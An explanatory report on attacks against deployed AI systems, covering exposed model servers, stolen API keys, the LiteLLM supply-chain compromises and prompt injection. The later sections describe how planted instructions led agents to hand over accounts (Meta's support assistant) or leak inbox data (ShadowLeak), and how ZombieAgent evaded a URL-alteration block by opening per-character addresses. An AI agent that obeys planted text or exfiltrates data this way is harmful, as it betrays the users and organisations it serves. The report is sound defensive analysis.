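# Hacking of deployed AI systems by criminals, hacktivists and extremists, and the claim that most institutions have been breached

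## What counts as hacking a deployed AI system?

Hacking an AI system means gaining access to it, or control over it, without the owner's permission. The targets are systems that organisations already use, such as customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and programs that sort documents or answer email. Criminals attack them for money, and political activists to make a point. It is harder to establish whether violent extremists attack them at all.

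Discussions of these attacks often bring up an older claim that hackers have already got into nearly every major institution, whether or not anyone there has noticed. Even if that is true, they have not necessarily got into most AI systems, because an intruder on a company's payroll server may not have reached its chatbot. A customer who tricks the chatbot into a rude reply may not have gained access to anything. We therefore need to define precisely both the system and what counts as hacking it.

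A deployed AI system is an AI model in real use, together with the servers, software, keys, data and tools it depends on. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, treat the model as one component of a larger system, although the model gets most of the attention.

### The layers of a company chatbot

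Suppose an electricity company puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot looks up answers in the company's help documents, reads letters and bills that customers upload, and can change customer accounts by updating an address, switching a tariff or paying out a credit balance to a bank card. Customers see only one text box, but an attacker has at least seven places to attack the system.

The central part of the system is the model, here a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to reply in ordinary prose. Anyone who can type to it can try to get it to break its rules, known as jailbreaking, or question it systematically to copy its behaviour or recover some of its training data. Someone who reaches the stored model file can alter the model itself. Academic research has concentrated on more mathematical attacks, in which a calculated change to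 a picture, too slight for a person to see, makes a model mistake a school bus for an ostrich. Smith and Ingram think an ordinary break-in is often more practical, assuming the attacker has a way in. That assumption is much more likely to hold for a server left open to the internet than for a well-run bank.

The application is the company's own code around the model: the web page, the instructions that precede every conversation, the document search, and the checks on outgoing text. An attacker's words enter the system here. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when the attacker hides it in something the model reads, such as one of those uploaded letters. The application can also have older kinds of weaknesses. If it pastes the model's replies into a web page without checking them, an attacker may be able to get the model to write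 code that a browser runs.

The layer underneath is the serving software, which loads the model onto a computer and passes requests to it. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) separates serving from inference, the work of producing each reply, although the same outsiders threaten both. They attack inference with prompt injection, and they attack the serving software by exhausting the machine's resources or tampering with its settings. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) adds that when several firms share one server, data cached for one may leak to another. It also argues for defending this layer first, because whoever runs the server sees all the traffic and has blunt, predictable controls, such as a cap on the number of requests, that work with any model.

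If the electricity company rents its model from an AI provider, its application holds an API key, a secret string that lets software use a paid service. A thief with that key can run their own work at the company's expense. Security people call this LLMjacking, and it can go on for weeks without the thief looking at any customer records. Other keys open the customer database, and losing one of those is much worse.

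The connected tools are the functions the chatbot uses to change accounts. They make it an agent, an AI system that can act as well as answer. An attacker might get this chatbot to pay out somebody else's credit balance if the payment function relies on the chatbot to identify the customer, whereas a chatbot that can only talk might give the attacker embarrassing text. Smith and Ingram make the same point about agents with access to a database or a command line, where a malicious request can cause the machine to run commands.

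Data means the help documents, uploaded letters, saved conversations, account records and the model's training data. An attacker who can read this data can steal it, but one who can change it may gain more, for instance by altering the payment details in a help document so that the chatbot passes the false details on to customers.

Finally, because the company will have written very little of the system itself, it is exposed to supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software or a supplier to reach everyone who relies on it. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) describes a shop whose website loads a chatbot from an outside firm's script. Attackers have long compromised web scripts of this kind, but the chatbot's script also has access to the logged-in customer's details and past conversations. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*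 (2026), a malicious adapter (a small add-on file that adjusts a model) can change the model's behavior while leaving the original file untouched, and a downloaded model can come with code that runs as soon as someone loads it.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study that pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, found that 48% of breaches of all kinds, not only breaches of AI systems, involved a third party such as a supplier.

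### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

An attack on an AI system is different from an attack that uses AI as a tool. Headlines about "AI hacking" cover both, and people often cite evidence of one as evidence of the other.

A criminal who has a language model write convincing emails to the electricity company's staff, steals a password that way and empties the billing database has carried out an attack with AI. The company could have suffered the same loss without owning any AI. Uploading a letter with hidden instructions for the company's chatbot is an attack on AI, even if the criminal wrote the letter by hand. A single campaign can be both. For example, someone who steals the company's API key and uses the rented model to write fraudulent emails has attacked the company's AI system in order to attack other people with it.

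Official guidance separates attacks on AI systems from attacks that use AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides the field into securing AI systems, thwarting attacks that use AI, and using AI for defence. NIST has since renamed the project *Cyber SI Profile*, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and kept the same division.

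Verizon's figures on attackers' use of AI are easily confused with figures on the hacking of AI systems. They cover attacks made with AI and don't measure how many chatbots have been broken into. The median attacker in the data sought AI help with 15 different documented techniques, and some sought it with 40 or 50. Most of the malicious software that AI helped to write used familiar techniques, and under 2.5% of the observations involved rare ones. The cases run only to November 2025, and Verizon expects the picture to have changed since then.

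### The attackers

In this report, criminals are people who break into systems for gain. A hacktivist is a person or group that hacks to make a political or moral point, and an extremist is one that supports violence or the overthrow of the political order for an ideology. Hacktivists and extremists differ in what they believe and support rather than how they hack, so they are hard to tell apart in the records. Verizon's motive categories, for example, include money, espionage and ideology, and "ideology" would cover both an animal-rights campaigner and a terrorist group.

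State hackers, who work for a government or on its behalf, often want to spy, so they have reason to stay quiet. But a hacktivist who wants publicity has reason to announce a break-in and may be tempted to exaggerate it. A lot of the talk about institutions that were hacked without noticing is about spies.

### Exposure, attempt, incident, breach

Attack statistics measure at least four different things. An exposure exists when outsiders can reach a system or the system has a known weakness, whether or not anyone has exploited it. An attempt is a hostile action against a system, successful or not. An incident is any security event that an organisation records, including leaks and mistakes with no attacker. A breach is confirmed unauthorised access to, or control over, a system or its data.

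Suppose an engineer at an electricity company moves its chatbot's model to a new server and forgets to require a password. The company now has an exposure, whether or not anyone finds the server. Two days later, a program that scans the internet for open servers finds it, and that evening a stranger starts sending it commands. These are attempts, and there may be one or ten thousand of them, depending on whether the log counts people, connections or commands. The stranger gets in, uses the model for a few days and opens a folder of saved customer conversations. When the engineer notices the odd traffic, closes the server and files a report, the company has an incident. It has a breach once somebody confirms from the logs that the stranger opened the folder.

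A survey of open servers, a log of hostile traffic, the company's own files and a public register of breaches could each include that week. If the company had kept no logs, the stranger would still have read the same conversations, but nobody could confirm it, and the week would be recorded as an incident without a breach. A low count of breaches can therefore result from poor records as well as good security.

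There is also no fixed ratio for converting one count into another. For example, *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), which proposes a way to classify AI security incidents, notes that one weakness can lead to many incidents and that one incident can depend on several weaknesses.

Definitions also differ between sources. Verizon reserves "breach" for confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party and excludes potential exposure. Someone who steals the electricity company's API key and runs up a large bill without reading any data has committed a breach in the broader sense, because they have taken control of something that is not theirs, but Verizon would count this only as an incident. Verizon's breaches also include cases with no hacker. Miscellaneous errors, such as sending records to the wrong person, account for 8% of breaches in the 2026 edition and 25% in the 2024 edition.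 Anyone who reads "breached" as "hacked" will therefore overcount hacks somewhat in the 2026 figures and considerably in the 2024 ones.

### MITRE ATLAS

Security teams often use the vocabulary of ATLAS to describe how an attack on AI worked. ATLAS is a public catalogue from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. It is based on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, people who attack a system with the owner's consent to find its weaknesses (MITRE, 2023). Its division into tactics and techniques comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Tactics are the attacker's goals along the way, such as getting in, stealing passwords or carrying data out, and techniques are particular methods for achieving them. If an attacker got the electricity company's chatbot to misuse its payment function,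 an analyst would look under "AI Agent Tool Invocation".

ATLAS includes attack techniques that may never have been used in a real incident. Since September 2025, each technique has carried a label for the evidence behind it, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. Writers who cite ATLAS as proof of what hackers are doing ought to check the label.

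The size of the catalogue is no better as a guide. It held 66 techniques in September 2025 and roughly 101 in the May 2026 release, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. Some of that growth reflects new kinds of attack, but a good part reflects more work on the catalogue. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) attributes more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, many of them about agents, to a joint project with firms including Microsoft and JPMorganChase. A few months earlier, the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) had listed agents among the gaps in ATLAS. It also criticized ATLAS for following documented attacks and not looking ahead. Although that is a drawback for designers, it helps anyone who wants to know what has already happened.

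### What a base rate needs

ATLAS catalogues attack methods. Measuring how common breaches are requires a base rate, which is the share of a defined population that experiences a defined event in a defined period. Most alarming statistics about hacking lack at least one of these definitions.

If 400 electricity companies ran a customer chatbot throughout 2026 and six of them confirmed a breach of it that year, the base rate would be 6/400, or 1.5% a year. If the survey had asked about attempts instead, all 400 might have reported one. The period also matters. If the rate stayed at 1.5% and each year were independent of the last, the share of companies with at least one breach after *n* years would be 1 − 0.985ⁿ, or about 7% after five years and 26% after twenty. The claim that an institution has been breached at some point has no time limit, so it becomes more likely to be true each year.

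Real figures on AI servers have the same problem. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites two counts of exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for running AI models on one's own machines. Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, listed nearly 20,000. Another research team counted 152,137 over 362 days. Both can be right, because the first is a snapshot and the second includes every address that appeared during that period. Neither is a base rate, because neither comes with the total number of Ollama installations, and a server on either list may never have been accessed by an attacker.

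Verizon's collection of more than 31,000 incidents from 145 countries, over 22,000 of them confirmed breaches, is the largest it has ever examined. It can't be used to work out what share of organisations have been breached, because nobody knows how many the contributors would have heard from if something had gone wrong. The industry breakdown is also a poor guide to rates. In finance and insurance, 1,300 of 3,809 incidents were confirmed breaches, about a third, while in healthcare 1,438 of 1,492 were, or 96%. Verizon cautions that reporting rules and sample sizes vary between industries. My guess is that the healthcare share is so high because hospitals that have to report lost patient records appear in the data mostly when they have lost some.

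## How do attackers get in through the servers, keys and software around a model?

An attacker can take over a company's chatbot without sending it a message. The server that runs the model may be open to the internet, a thief may have copied a key that the company's software uses, or someone may have tampered with a package that the company's engineers install. One product, LiteLLM, was involved in cases of all three kinds in 2026.

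LiteLLM is a gateway that forwards requests from a company's applications to AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It therefore has to hold the company's keys for those providers, often all in one database. Developers download it about 23 million times a week, according to a count by the security firm Socket reported in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The firm that maintains the software is also called LiteLLM.

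### Open and unpatched servers

The easiest server to get into is one with no password. According to Orca Security, vLLM, a widely used program for running models, does not require one by default. That is reasonable on a researcher's own machine, but it becomes a problem once somebody connects the machine to the internet. Many Ollama servers are exposed because people put them online without a password in the same way. A stranger who finds such a server can use the model and, depending on the set-up, may be able to copy it.

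An open server that controls agents is worse, because a stranger can make the agents act. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker*, a list of short entries from a company that sells AI security products, includes PraisonAI, a program for running teams of agents. Its users had put it online without requiring a login to send it commands. Scanners started probing for this weakness within four hours of it becoming public in May 2026.

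A password would have stopped those scanners, but it doesn't help much if the flaw is in the code that runs before the password check. vLLM had such a flaw, CVE-2026-22778 (CVE numbers identify entries in a public register of software flaws). It scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity when it became public on 2 February 2026, and it combined two mistakes:

- When someone sent vLLM a broken image, the error message gave away a location in the server's memory. Operating systems shuffle those locations so that attackers have to guess them. The leak cut the number of possible guesses from about 4 billion to about 8.
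- A video decoder that vLLM borrows from another project could write past the end of the memory set aside for it. A malformed video could exploit this to make the server run an attacker's commands.

Servers that required a key were still at risk, because requests to one route reached the decoder before vLLM checked the key. Servers that didn't handle video were not affected.

There is no confirmed case of anyone using this flaw in an attack. Orca Security knew of none at the time of disclosure, and MITRE's record, *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), listed exploitation as "none" on 3 February. Both reports date from the first days, though, and Orca expected attempts to follow quickly because the public write-up had enough detail to reproduce the attack. An intruder who could run any command on the server could also have deleted the logs. The flaw certainly exposed anyone running the affected versions,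 but it is unknown whether attackers ever used it. Updating to version 0.14.1 closed it, and so would keeping the server off the public internet.

Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) says attackers exploited CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in LiteLLM's gateway, within 36 hours, going after databases that held provider keys. The 36-hour figure comes from *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026), a report by the cloud security firm Sysdig, but Clark saw less than the word "exploited" suggests.

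When an application sends LiteLLM a request, it includes a key, which LiteLLM looks up in its database. The affected versions inserted whatever the caller sent as the key directly into the database command. A caller could therefore send text that the database would run as instructions, and reach other tables without logging in. This is SQL injection, one of the oldest attacks on websites. The standard fix, which is equally old, is to pass the caller's text to the database separately from the command, so that it can never become part of the command. LiteLLM did this in version 1.83.7.

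Early on 26 April 2026, Sysdig recorded someone trying to exploit the flaw. Over 21 minutes, the attacker targeted three tables, which hold the keys LiteLLM issues to its users, the stored provider keys and the server's settings. They ignored the lists of users and teams. When one table name didn't work, they tried again with LiteLLM's unusual capitalisation, so Clark thinks they had read the source code or had a language model's help. A second address on the same network later sent a similar set of requests in 25 seconds, apparently using a script, and then the activity stopped. Sysdig saw no sign that the attacker had obtained a working key, and nobody used one, so this report counts the incident as an attempt rather than a breach.

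Clark counts the 36 hours from 24 April, when GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, listed the flaw in its global database. LiteLLM had posted the warning on its own page on 20 April, more than five days before the first recorded attempt. LiteLLM says it learned of the flaw through its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting weaknesses, and released the fix before publishing the warning. The later date matters more for companies that rely on automatic alerts, since those draw on the global database. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA cut the deadline for patching the highest-risk flaws to three days, but a company that took three days from the alert would still have been running the old version when the attacker arrived.

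Clark advises owners of any vulnerable gateway that was reachable from the internet to replace every key in it, even without evidence of theft. This is sensible because keys are easy to replace. But a survey of how many companies had treated their keys as stolen would mostly count precautions rather than thefts.

### Stolen keys and tokens

An attacker with a valid key doesn't need to exploit a flaw. In August 2025 thieves stole access tokens from Drift, a chat product from the sales-software firm Salesloft. Companies use Drift to talk to potential customers on their websites, and many had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records.

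Connections of this kind usually rely on OAuth, a system in which the customer approves the link once and the chat product receives a token to use from then on. The token replaces the password, so anyone who holds it can do whatever the customer allowed the product to do, normally without a second proof of identity. The thieves could therefore use Drift's tokens to enter its customers' Salesforce accounts without tricking the chatbot.

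Sophos treats the theft as evidence that criminals now target the logins around AI services, but gives no number of victims. The figure in circulation, several hundred customers, is plausible for a supplier that held tokens for so many clients, but should be treated as approximate. A customer could have done little about a theft at its supplier, but it could have limited the damage by giving Drift access only to the records it needed and by accepting the token only from Drift's own servers.

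In April 2026, an attacker also used an AI product to reach a more valuable target, the web-hosting company Vercel. According to PointGuard AI, the attacker got the login of an employee at Context AI, which makes an AI tool used at Vercel. Someone had given that tool an "Allow All" permission, which the attacker used to get into Vercel's systems. Customer credentials from the theft went up for sale on a criminal forum for $2 million.

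Other attackers steal keys to use AI models at the owner's expense, which is called LLMjacking. Sophos has found criminals selling access to Claude, ChatGPT and Grok through other people's keys. In October 2026 attackers took provider keys that users had stored in OpenCode Console, a service for people who write code with AI. PointGuard AI puts the share of affected users at about 1.4%, and some of them found charges of more than $1,000 the next morning. A spending limit on each key would have capped the charges but not prevented the theft.

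Attackers can also use stolen logins to reach models that the public cannot use. PointGuard AI's entry for 22 April 2026 describes a small group that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. The group used a contractor's credentials and worked out the web address from information leaked from a different company. The defences of a vendor with access to the model mattered more than Anthropic's.

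Some attackers steal keys with infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins from a computer. PointGuard AI reported in September 2026 that these programs now also take the login files of AI coding assistants. A stolen session file can let the thief continue as the user without further checks. Companies also leak keys themselves. In March, LiteLLM disclosed that one of its logging features could write callers' secret keys in plain text into records that administrators could read. In May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a master key, which led to the October attack described below.

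### Tampered software

Supply-chain attacks on AI applications often go through public package registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Each package may install others, so one malicious version of a popular package can reach companies that never chose to install it.

That happened to LiteLLM on 24 March 2026, when a criminal group called TeamPCP put two backdoored versions on PyPI. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) links this attack to an earlier one on Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. Aqua, the company behind Trivy, had replaced its secrets after a first intrusion, but not all at once. The attackers may have used a token that still worked to copy the new secrets as Aqua created them. On 19 March they tampered with Trivy.

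JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* describes the likely next step. LiteLLM's build system, the automated jobs that turn source code into a release, downloaded the newest version of Trivy on each run without checking that it was genuine. The malicious version copied the passwords it found there, including those for publishing on PyPI. LiteLLM has accepted this account, and its *security townhall updates* add that all its build steps shared one environment, which helped the attackers.

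This step is not certain, however. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* found that every run it sampled from the obvious build job's logs between 19 and 24 March had installed the clean version of Trivy. The tampered copy may have come in another way.

Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the package seriously disrupted his computer. PyPI quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes, but they might have stayed up longer if the malware had been better written.

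In August the security firm Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive of material stolen in the attack and connected it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Cisco. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, describes credentials that "may have" been exposed. That caution is right, because a company's domain can end up in such an archive when one contractor's laptop held a single login. Its presence there doesn't show that anyone used the login or that it still worked.

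SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* links the tampered LiteLLM to a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. The breach raised fears about AI labs' private training methods and contractors' personal details, and Meta paused its work with Mercor.

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes separate environments for the build steps and stricter checks. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the company also signed its releases, and allowed only an account tied to one particular laptop in its office to publish them. On 21 October an attacker published a malicious version 1.107.0 all the same. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, set out the company's own findings:

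1. On 27 May someone put a configuration file in a public folder on GitHub. It contained the master key to an experimental tool that LiteLLM used to run coding agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and made a list of keys to cancel, but nobody cancelled the master key.
2. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the tool. The tool needed a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes, and the company had given it one from the account that owned everything LiteLLM kept there. The attacker copied the token.
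3. The attacker then ran jobs inside the company's private code folders that sent out any secrets within reach. This produced the tokens of two more engineers and access to several internal systems, where the attacker looked mainly for AI providers' keys.
4. Next, the attacker tried to make the release system fetch its code from a look-alike folder, whose address differed from the real one by a hyphen. The change needed an approval that the attacker couldn't get, so they used the owner's token to switch the protection off.
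5. On 21 October the attacker started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. The rule about the office device would have been in the way, but the company had relaxed it that week to get bug fixes out faster.

Jensen and Wang point out that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. They think the attacker used several identities to draw less attention in the logs. LiteLLM's first theory was that the attacker had used a recently patched flaw and found the tokens in log files. It withdrew the theory two days later, but the Help Net Security and IT-Administrator articles reporting it are still online.

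Cancelling the master key at any time in the four and a half months after the leak would have stopped the attack at the start, and a token with narrower rights would have stopped it at the second step.

Customers had few ways to spot the bad release. Checking the signature would not have helped, because LiteLLM's own system had signed it. A careful customer might have noticed that the build record for the downloadable server image named a source folder that differed from the correct one by one hyphen.

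Security firms noticed the attack on LiteLLM within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*. LiteLLM found out more than an hour later, shortly before 6 a.m. in California. The infected package was on PyPI for an hour and three-quarters. Ready-made server images carrying the same malware stayed up for over two and a half hours, partly because the company had to wake the people who could remove them.

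The malware ran whenever Python started on the affected computer, even if the program was unrelated to LiteLLM. It collected cloud logins, browser passwords and the login files of AI coding tools such as Codex, Claude and Cursor. It also tried to read the provider keys stored in LiteLLM gateways, though Socket's researchers caution that this doesn't show what the attacker got.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate by Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, that there were 49,000 downloads. That isn't the number of victims, since one company's build system may download the same package many times a day, and security firms download it to study it. LiteLLM normally gets 23 million downloads a week, so 49,000 is about a fifth of what it would normally get in that time. Many of the other downloads were probably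 requests for a particular older version.

Wiz saw the attacker use some of the stolen data. About four and a half hours after the data left the victims' computers, the attacker was testing Amazon cloud logins and checking which AI models each account could run. In a few accounts, they then listed the users and access keys. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, when Martin was writing, so no public list of victims would have included these break-ins.

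Attackers also tamper with add-ons for AI coding tools. PointGuard AI describes codexui-android, an npm package for OpenAI's Codex with over 29,000 downloads a week. For a month it secretly sent users' Codex logins to an attacker, who could then read their code and spend their credit. Sophos reports that Nx Console, an extension for a popular code editor, was compromised and spread malware that stole credentials, and that fake download pages for Claude installed a program giving attackers remote control. LiteLLM's *Security Update* explains that in May, TeamPCP published a version of the package for using Mistral's models that Mistral had never released. None of these sources reports how many people lost anything.

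Waiting a day before installing any new version would have protected companies from both malicious LiteLLM releases, since neither lasted two hours on PyPI. It would not have helped against codexui-android, which went unnoticed for a month. Waiting also delays security fixes, and with CVE-2026-42208 the safest companies were those that updated at once. Companies can exempt security fixes from the wait, but that gives attackers a reason to label a malicious release as a security fix. LiteLLM's answer is to send fixes for the most severe flaws privately to organisations before publishing them. It argues that attackers with AI agents can now work out a flaw from its published fix before most users have updated. However, users outside the private scheme stay vulnerable for longer without knowing it.

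### How much of this is specific to AI?

Few of these methods are new. SQL injection, a key left in a public file and a poisoned package would all be familiar to someone who had spent the past fifteen years securing an online shop. SC Media reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing AI incidents from the first quarter of 2026. OWASP found attackers exploiting logins, suppliers and the software that connects models to other systems, and blamed many of the risks on bad settings, excessive permissions and poor design. That fits Drift, Vercel and the October attack on LiteLLM well, but fits the vLLM flaw and CVE-2026-42208 less well because those were ordinary programming errors.

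AI does change what a thief can get. Clark notes that one entry in a LiteLLM database may hold an OpenAI key with a monthly limit in the tens of thousands of dollars, next to keys for Anthropic and Amazon. Losing such a database is closer to losing a cloud account than to losing the database behind a typical website. The keys are also easy to turn into money, because anyone can use a model and many people want to do so cheaply. This helps explain why the October attacker looked for provider keys inside LiteLLM and then for AI models in the victims' cloud accounts.

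The software is also new, and people often install it in a hurry. Clark says that development teams frequently set up gateways without the usual security review, so the keys are stored on machines that nobody is monitoring. Cloud storage had the same problems in its early years, and the security of this software may improve as cloud storage's did.

Coding agents are more likely to make a real difference to the risk. Sophos worries that an agent could install a tampered package minutes after an attacker publishes it, without anyone reviewing the change. Agents also need permissions to do useful work, which gives attackers more tokens to steal. LiteLLM's experimental tool held the keys to the whole company because someone wanted agents to be able to propose code changes. A person made that mistake, and companies made similar ones long before agents existed, but they now have many more chances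 to make it.

This makes it hard to say which breaches count as breaches of AI systems. PointGuard AI reasonably lists LiteLLM version 1.107.0 as an AI incident, since LiteLLM is part of many deployed AI systems. But suppose an engineer at the electricity company had installed it on a laptop that morning to try it out, and lost the password to the payroll system. The attacker would have got in through AI software without touching the company's chatbot, and whether that was recorded as an attack on AI would depend on who classified it.

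## How do attackers take control through the text a model reads?

An attacker without a stolen key or access to the server can still give the model something to read. The electricity company's chatbot, for example, takes messages from anyone who opens the website and reads any letters customers upload.

### Why models confuse instructions with data

Each time a customer writes to the chatbot, the application assembles one text from the company's instructions, the conversation so far, passages from the help documents and the contents of any uploaded letter. The model processes all of it as a single sequence, with no separate input for instructions, and produces its reply one fragment at a time.

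Developers use special markers to show where the company's instructions end and the customer's words begin, and they train the model to give the company's instructions priority. But this is only a tendency learned from examples. No software enforces it, and unusual text can defeat it. LiteLLM could permanently fix its SQL injection flaw by sending the caller's text to the database separately from the command. A language model has no such separate channel, because commands and data both reach it as text.

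Telling the model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document wouldn't work. People ask agents to go through a to-do list, or to install a program by following its manual, and the agent can't do those tasks without following the document's instructions.

Prompt injection exploits this confusion. The attacker either types to the model directly or plants text for the model to read, usually while it is working for someone else.

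Many successful attacks imitate text that models learn to follow. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large public hacking contest in which attackers put new rules between copies of the markers that surround the owner's instructions. Variants of this method worked against every model in the contest. Other attackers forged the model's own reasoning to make a forbidden request appear to have already passed a safety check.

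Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, sorted the attacks from a later contest into 27 strategies. Forged reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, but its lead over the next strategies was small. The organisers had also switched off reasoning in most of the models, so the strategy may work differently on models that reason before they answer. A more worrying attack used a template that presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes of wording, it worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models from several companies, which suggests a weakness in how the whole industry trains models to follow instructions.

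### From planted text to harm

Getting a model to follow the wrong instructions does no damage by itself. Four things have to come together:

1. The attacker's text reaches the model.
2. The model follows it.
3. The system has access to something the attacker wants, such as account records or a payment function.
4. The system has a channel through which it can act, or through which the attacker can collect the result.

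A stranger might ask an electricity company's chatbot for a neighbour's account details. If the model complies and the look-up function accepts any account number, the details appear in the stranger's own chat. A criminal could instead email a customer a fake bill with hidden instructions and hope that the customer uploads it to the chatbot. Stealing data this way is harder because the criminal can't see the conversation and needs another way to get the data out, such as having the chatbot open a web address that the criminal controls. The criminal doesn't need to get any data out if the hidden instructions are to pay the customer's credit balance to the criminal's card.

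### The Meta support assistant

In the most damaging public case of 2026, attackers didn't need hidden text. In March, Meta began giving Facebook and Instagram users an AI support assistant that could reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Meta had a good reason to offer one, because Instagram's human support was notoriously poor and getting back into a locked account could take weeks. Meta says its automated agents raised the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in a year.

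The attackers connected through a VPN, a service that disguises an internet user's location, so that they seemed to be near the victim's home town. They started a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant, gave the victim's username and asked it to link the account to an email address they controlled. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address. When they typed the code into the chat, the assistant let them choose a new password. The Decoder repeats a claim from a single security blog that some attackers also got past a video-selfie check by using AI to animate the victim's public photos.

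The hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House, dormant since 2017, the cosmetics chain Sephora, the home-security company SimpliSafe, and John Bentivegna, the US Space Force's chief master sergeant. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that pro-Iranian images and messages appeared on the Obama White House account and Bentivegna's account, and that pro-Iran hackers posted a video of the method on Telegram. They also claimed to have taken short usernames worth more than half a million dollars in total.

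Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the system should have checked that the email address given for a reset link matched the one on the account. Because of a bug, it sent the link to whatever address the person gave. The attackers could then log in unless the owner had switched on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity. The hackers also said the method failed on accounts with that protection.

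Meta discovered the problem on 31 May, the day instructions began to spread on Telegram. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April, so people may have been using the flaw for about six weeks before Meta noticed.

The Maine filing lists 20,225 people affected. Isaac and Tan's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026), a New York Times story based on internal Meta documents, reports that about 34,000 accounts were affected, 20,000 of them were breached, and hackers changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The 20,000 figure is probably a little high. Meta describes the count in its Nebraska letter as an upper bound, because some of the people who reset a password through the tool may have owned the account.

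Meta switched off the tool on the day it found the problem, cancelled outstanding reset links and made affected users prove their identity again. It promised to fix the check before relaunching. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that hijackings continued for a day after Meta declared the problem solved. The internal documents show that Meta paused only one experiment, a chat for forgotten passwords, and left its other AI support products running. Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton*, a Swedish report from the autumn, said the same support function was being extended to more countries.

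### Was it prompt injection?

The Indian Express (2026) and The Decoder called the Meta case prompt injection. Arthur, a company that sells AI monitoring, quotes a Sophos researcher who agrees. Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term, thought the case hardly qualified. Meta maintains that the AI tool worked as intended and that the bug was in separate code.

The usual definition literally fits, because text made a model follow an attacker's instructions. But Meta had built the assistant to take requests from people who couldn't log in. The attackers asked for a service it offered, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they had to override any of its rules. An ordinary web form with the same missing check would have let them get the same link by typing in their address. Meta has an interest in clearing its AI of blame, but its explanation fits what the hackers' videos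 show.

The case is therefore better described as a failure to verify identity. A model that resisted every injection might still have sent the codes, whereas one working check in the software would have stopped the attackers, however persuasive they were. Some commentators call it a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that an outsider manipulates into using privileges the outsider lacks. The term accurately describes this case and many prompt injections.

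It was still a breach of a deployed AI system, because the attackers gained control of accounts through the assistant's functions. But it is weak evidence that criminals now use prompt injection on a large scale, since the attackers barely needed it.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Two attacks on ChatGPT are much clearer examples of injection, although researchers carried them out. Zvika Babo of the security firm Radware found both, working with two colleagues on the one called ShadowLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* explains how they worked.

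The ShadowLeak attack targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that can read a user's Gmail inbox and browse the web. The attacker sent the user an email with instructions hidden in white text on a white background or in microscopic type. The user didn't have to open the email. When the user later asked the agent to work with the inbox, the agent read the hidden instructions, collected private data and opened a web address belonging to the attacker with the data added to the end. A website's owner can see every address that visitors request, so opening the address gave the attacker the data.

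The request came from OpenAI's servers and never passed through the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its own network would have seen nothing.

OpenAI responded by stopping ChatGPT from altering web addresses, even when a user tells it to. ZombieAgent got round this with a set of addresses that the attacker prepared in advance, each standing for one letter or digit. The hidden instructions had ChatGPT open them in the order that spelled out the stolen text, so it never had to alter an address. An attacker who can see which of several addresses an agent opens can still receive data this way.

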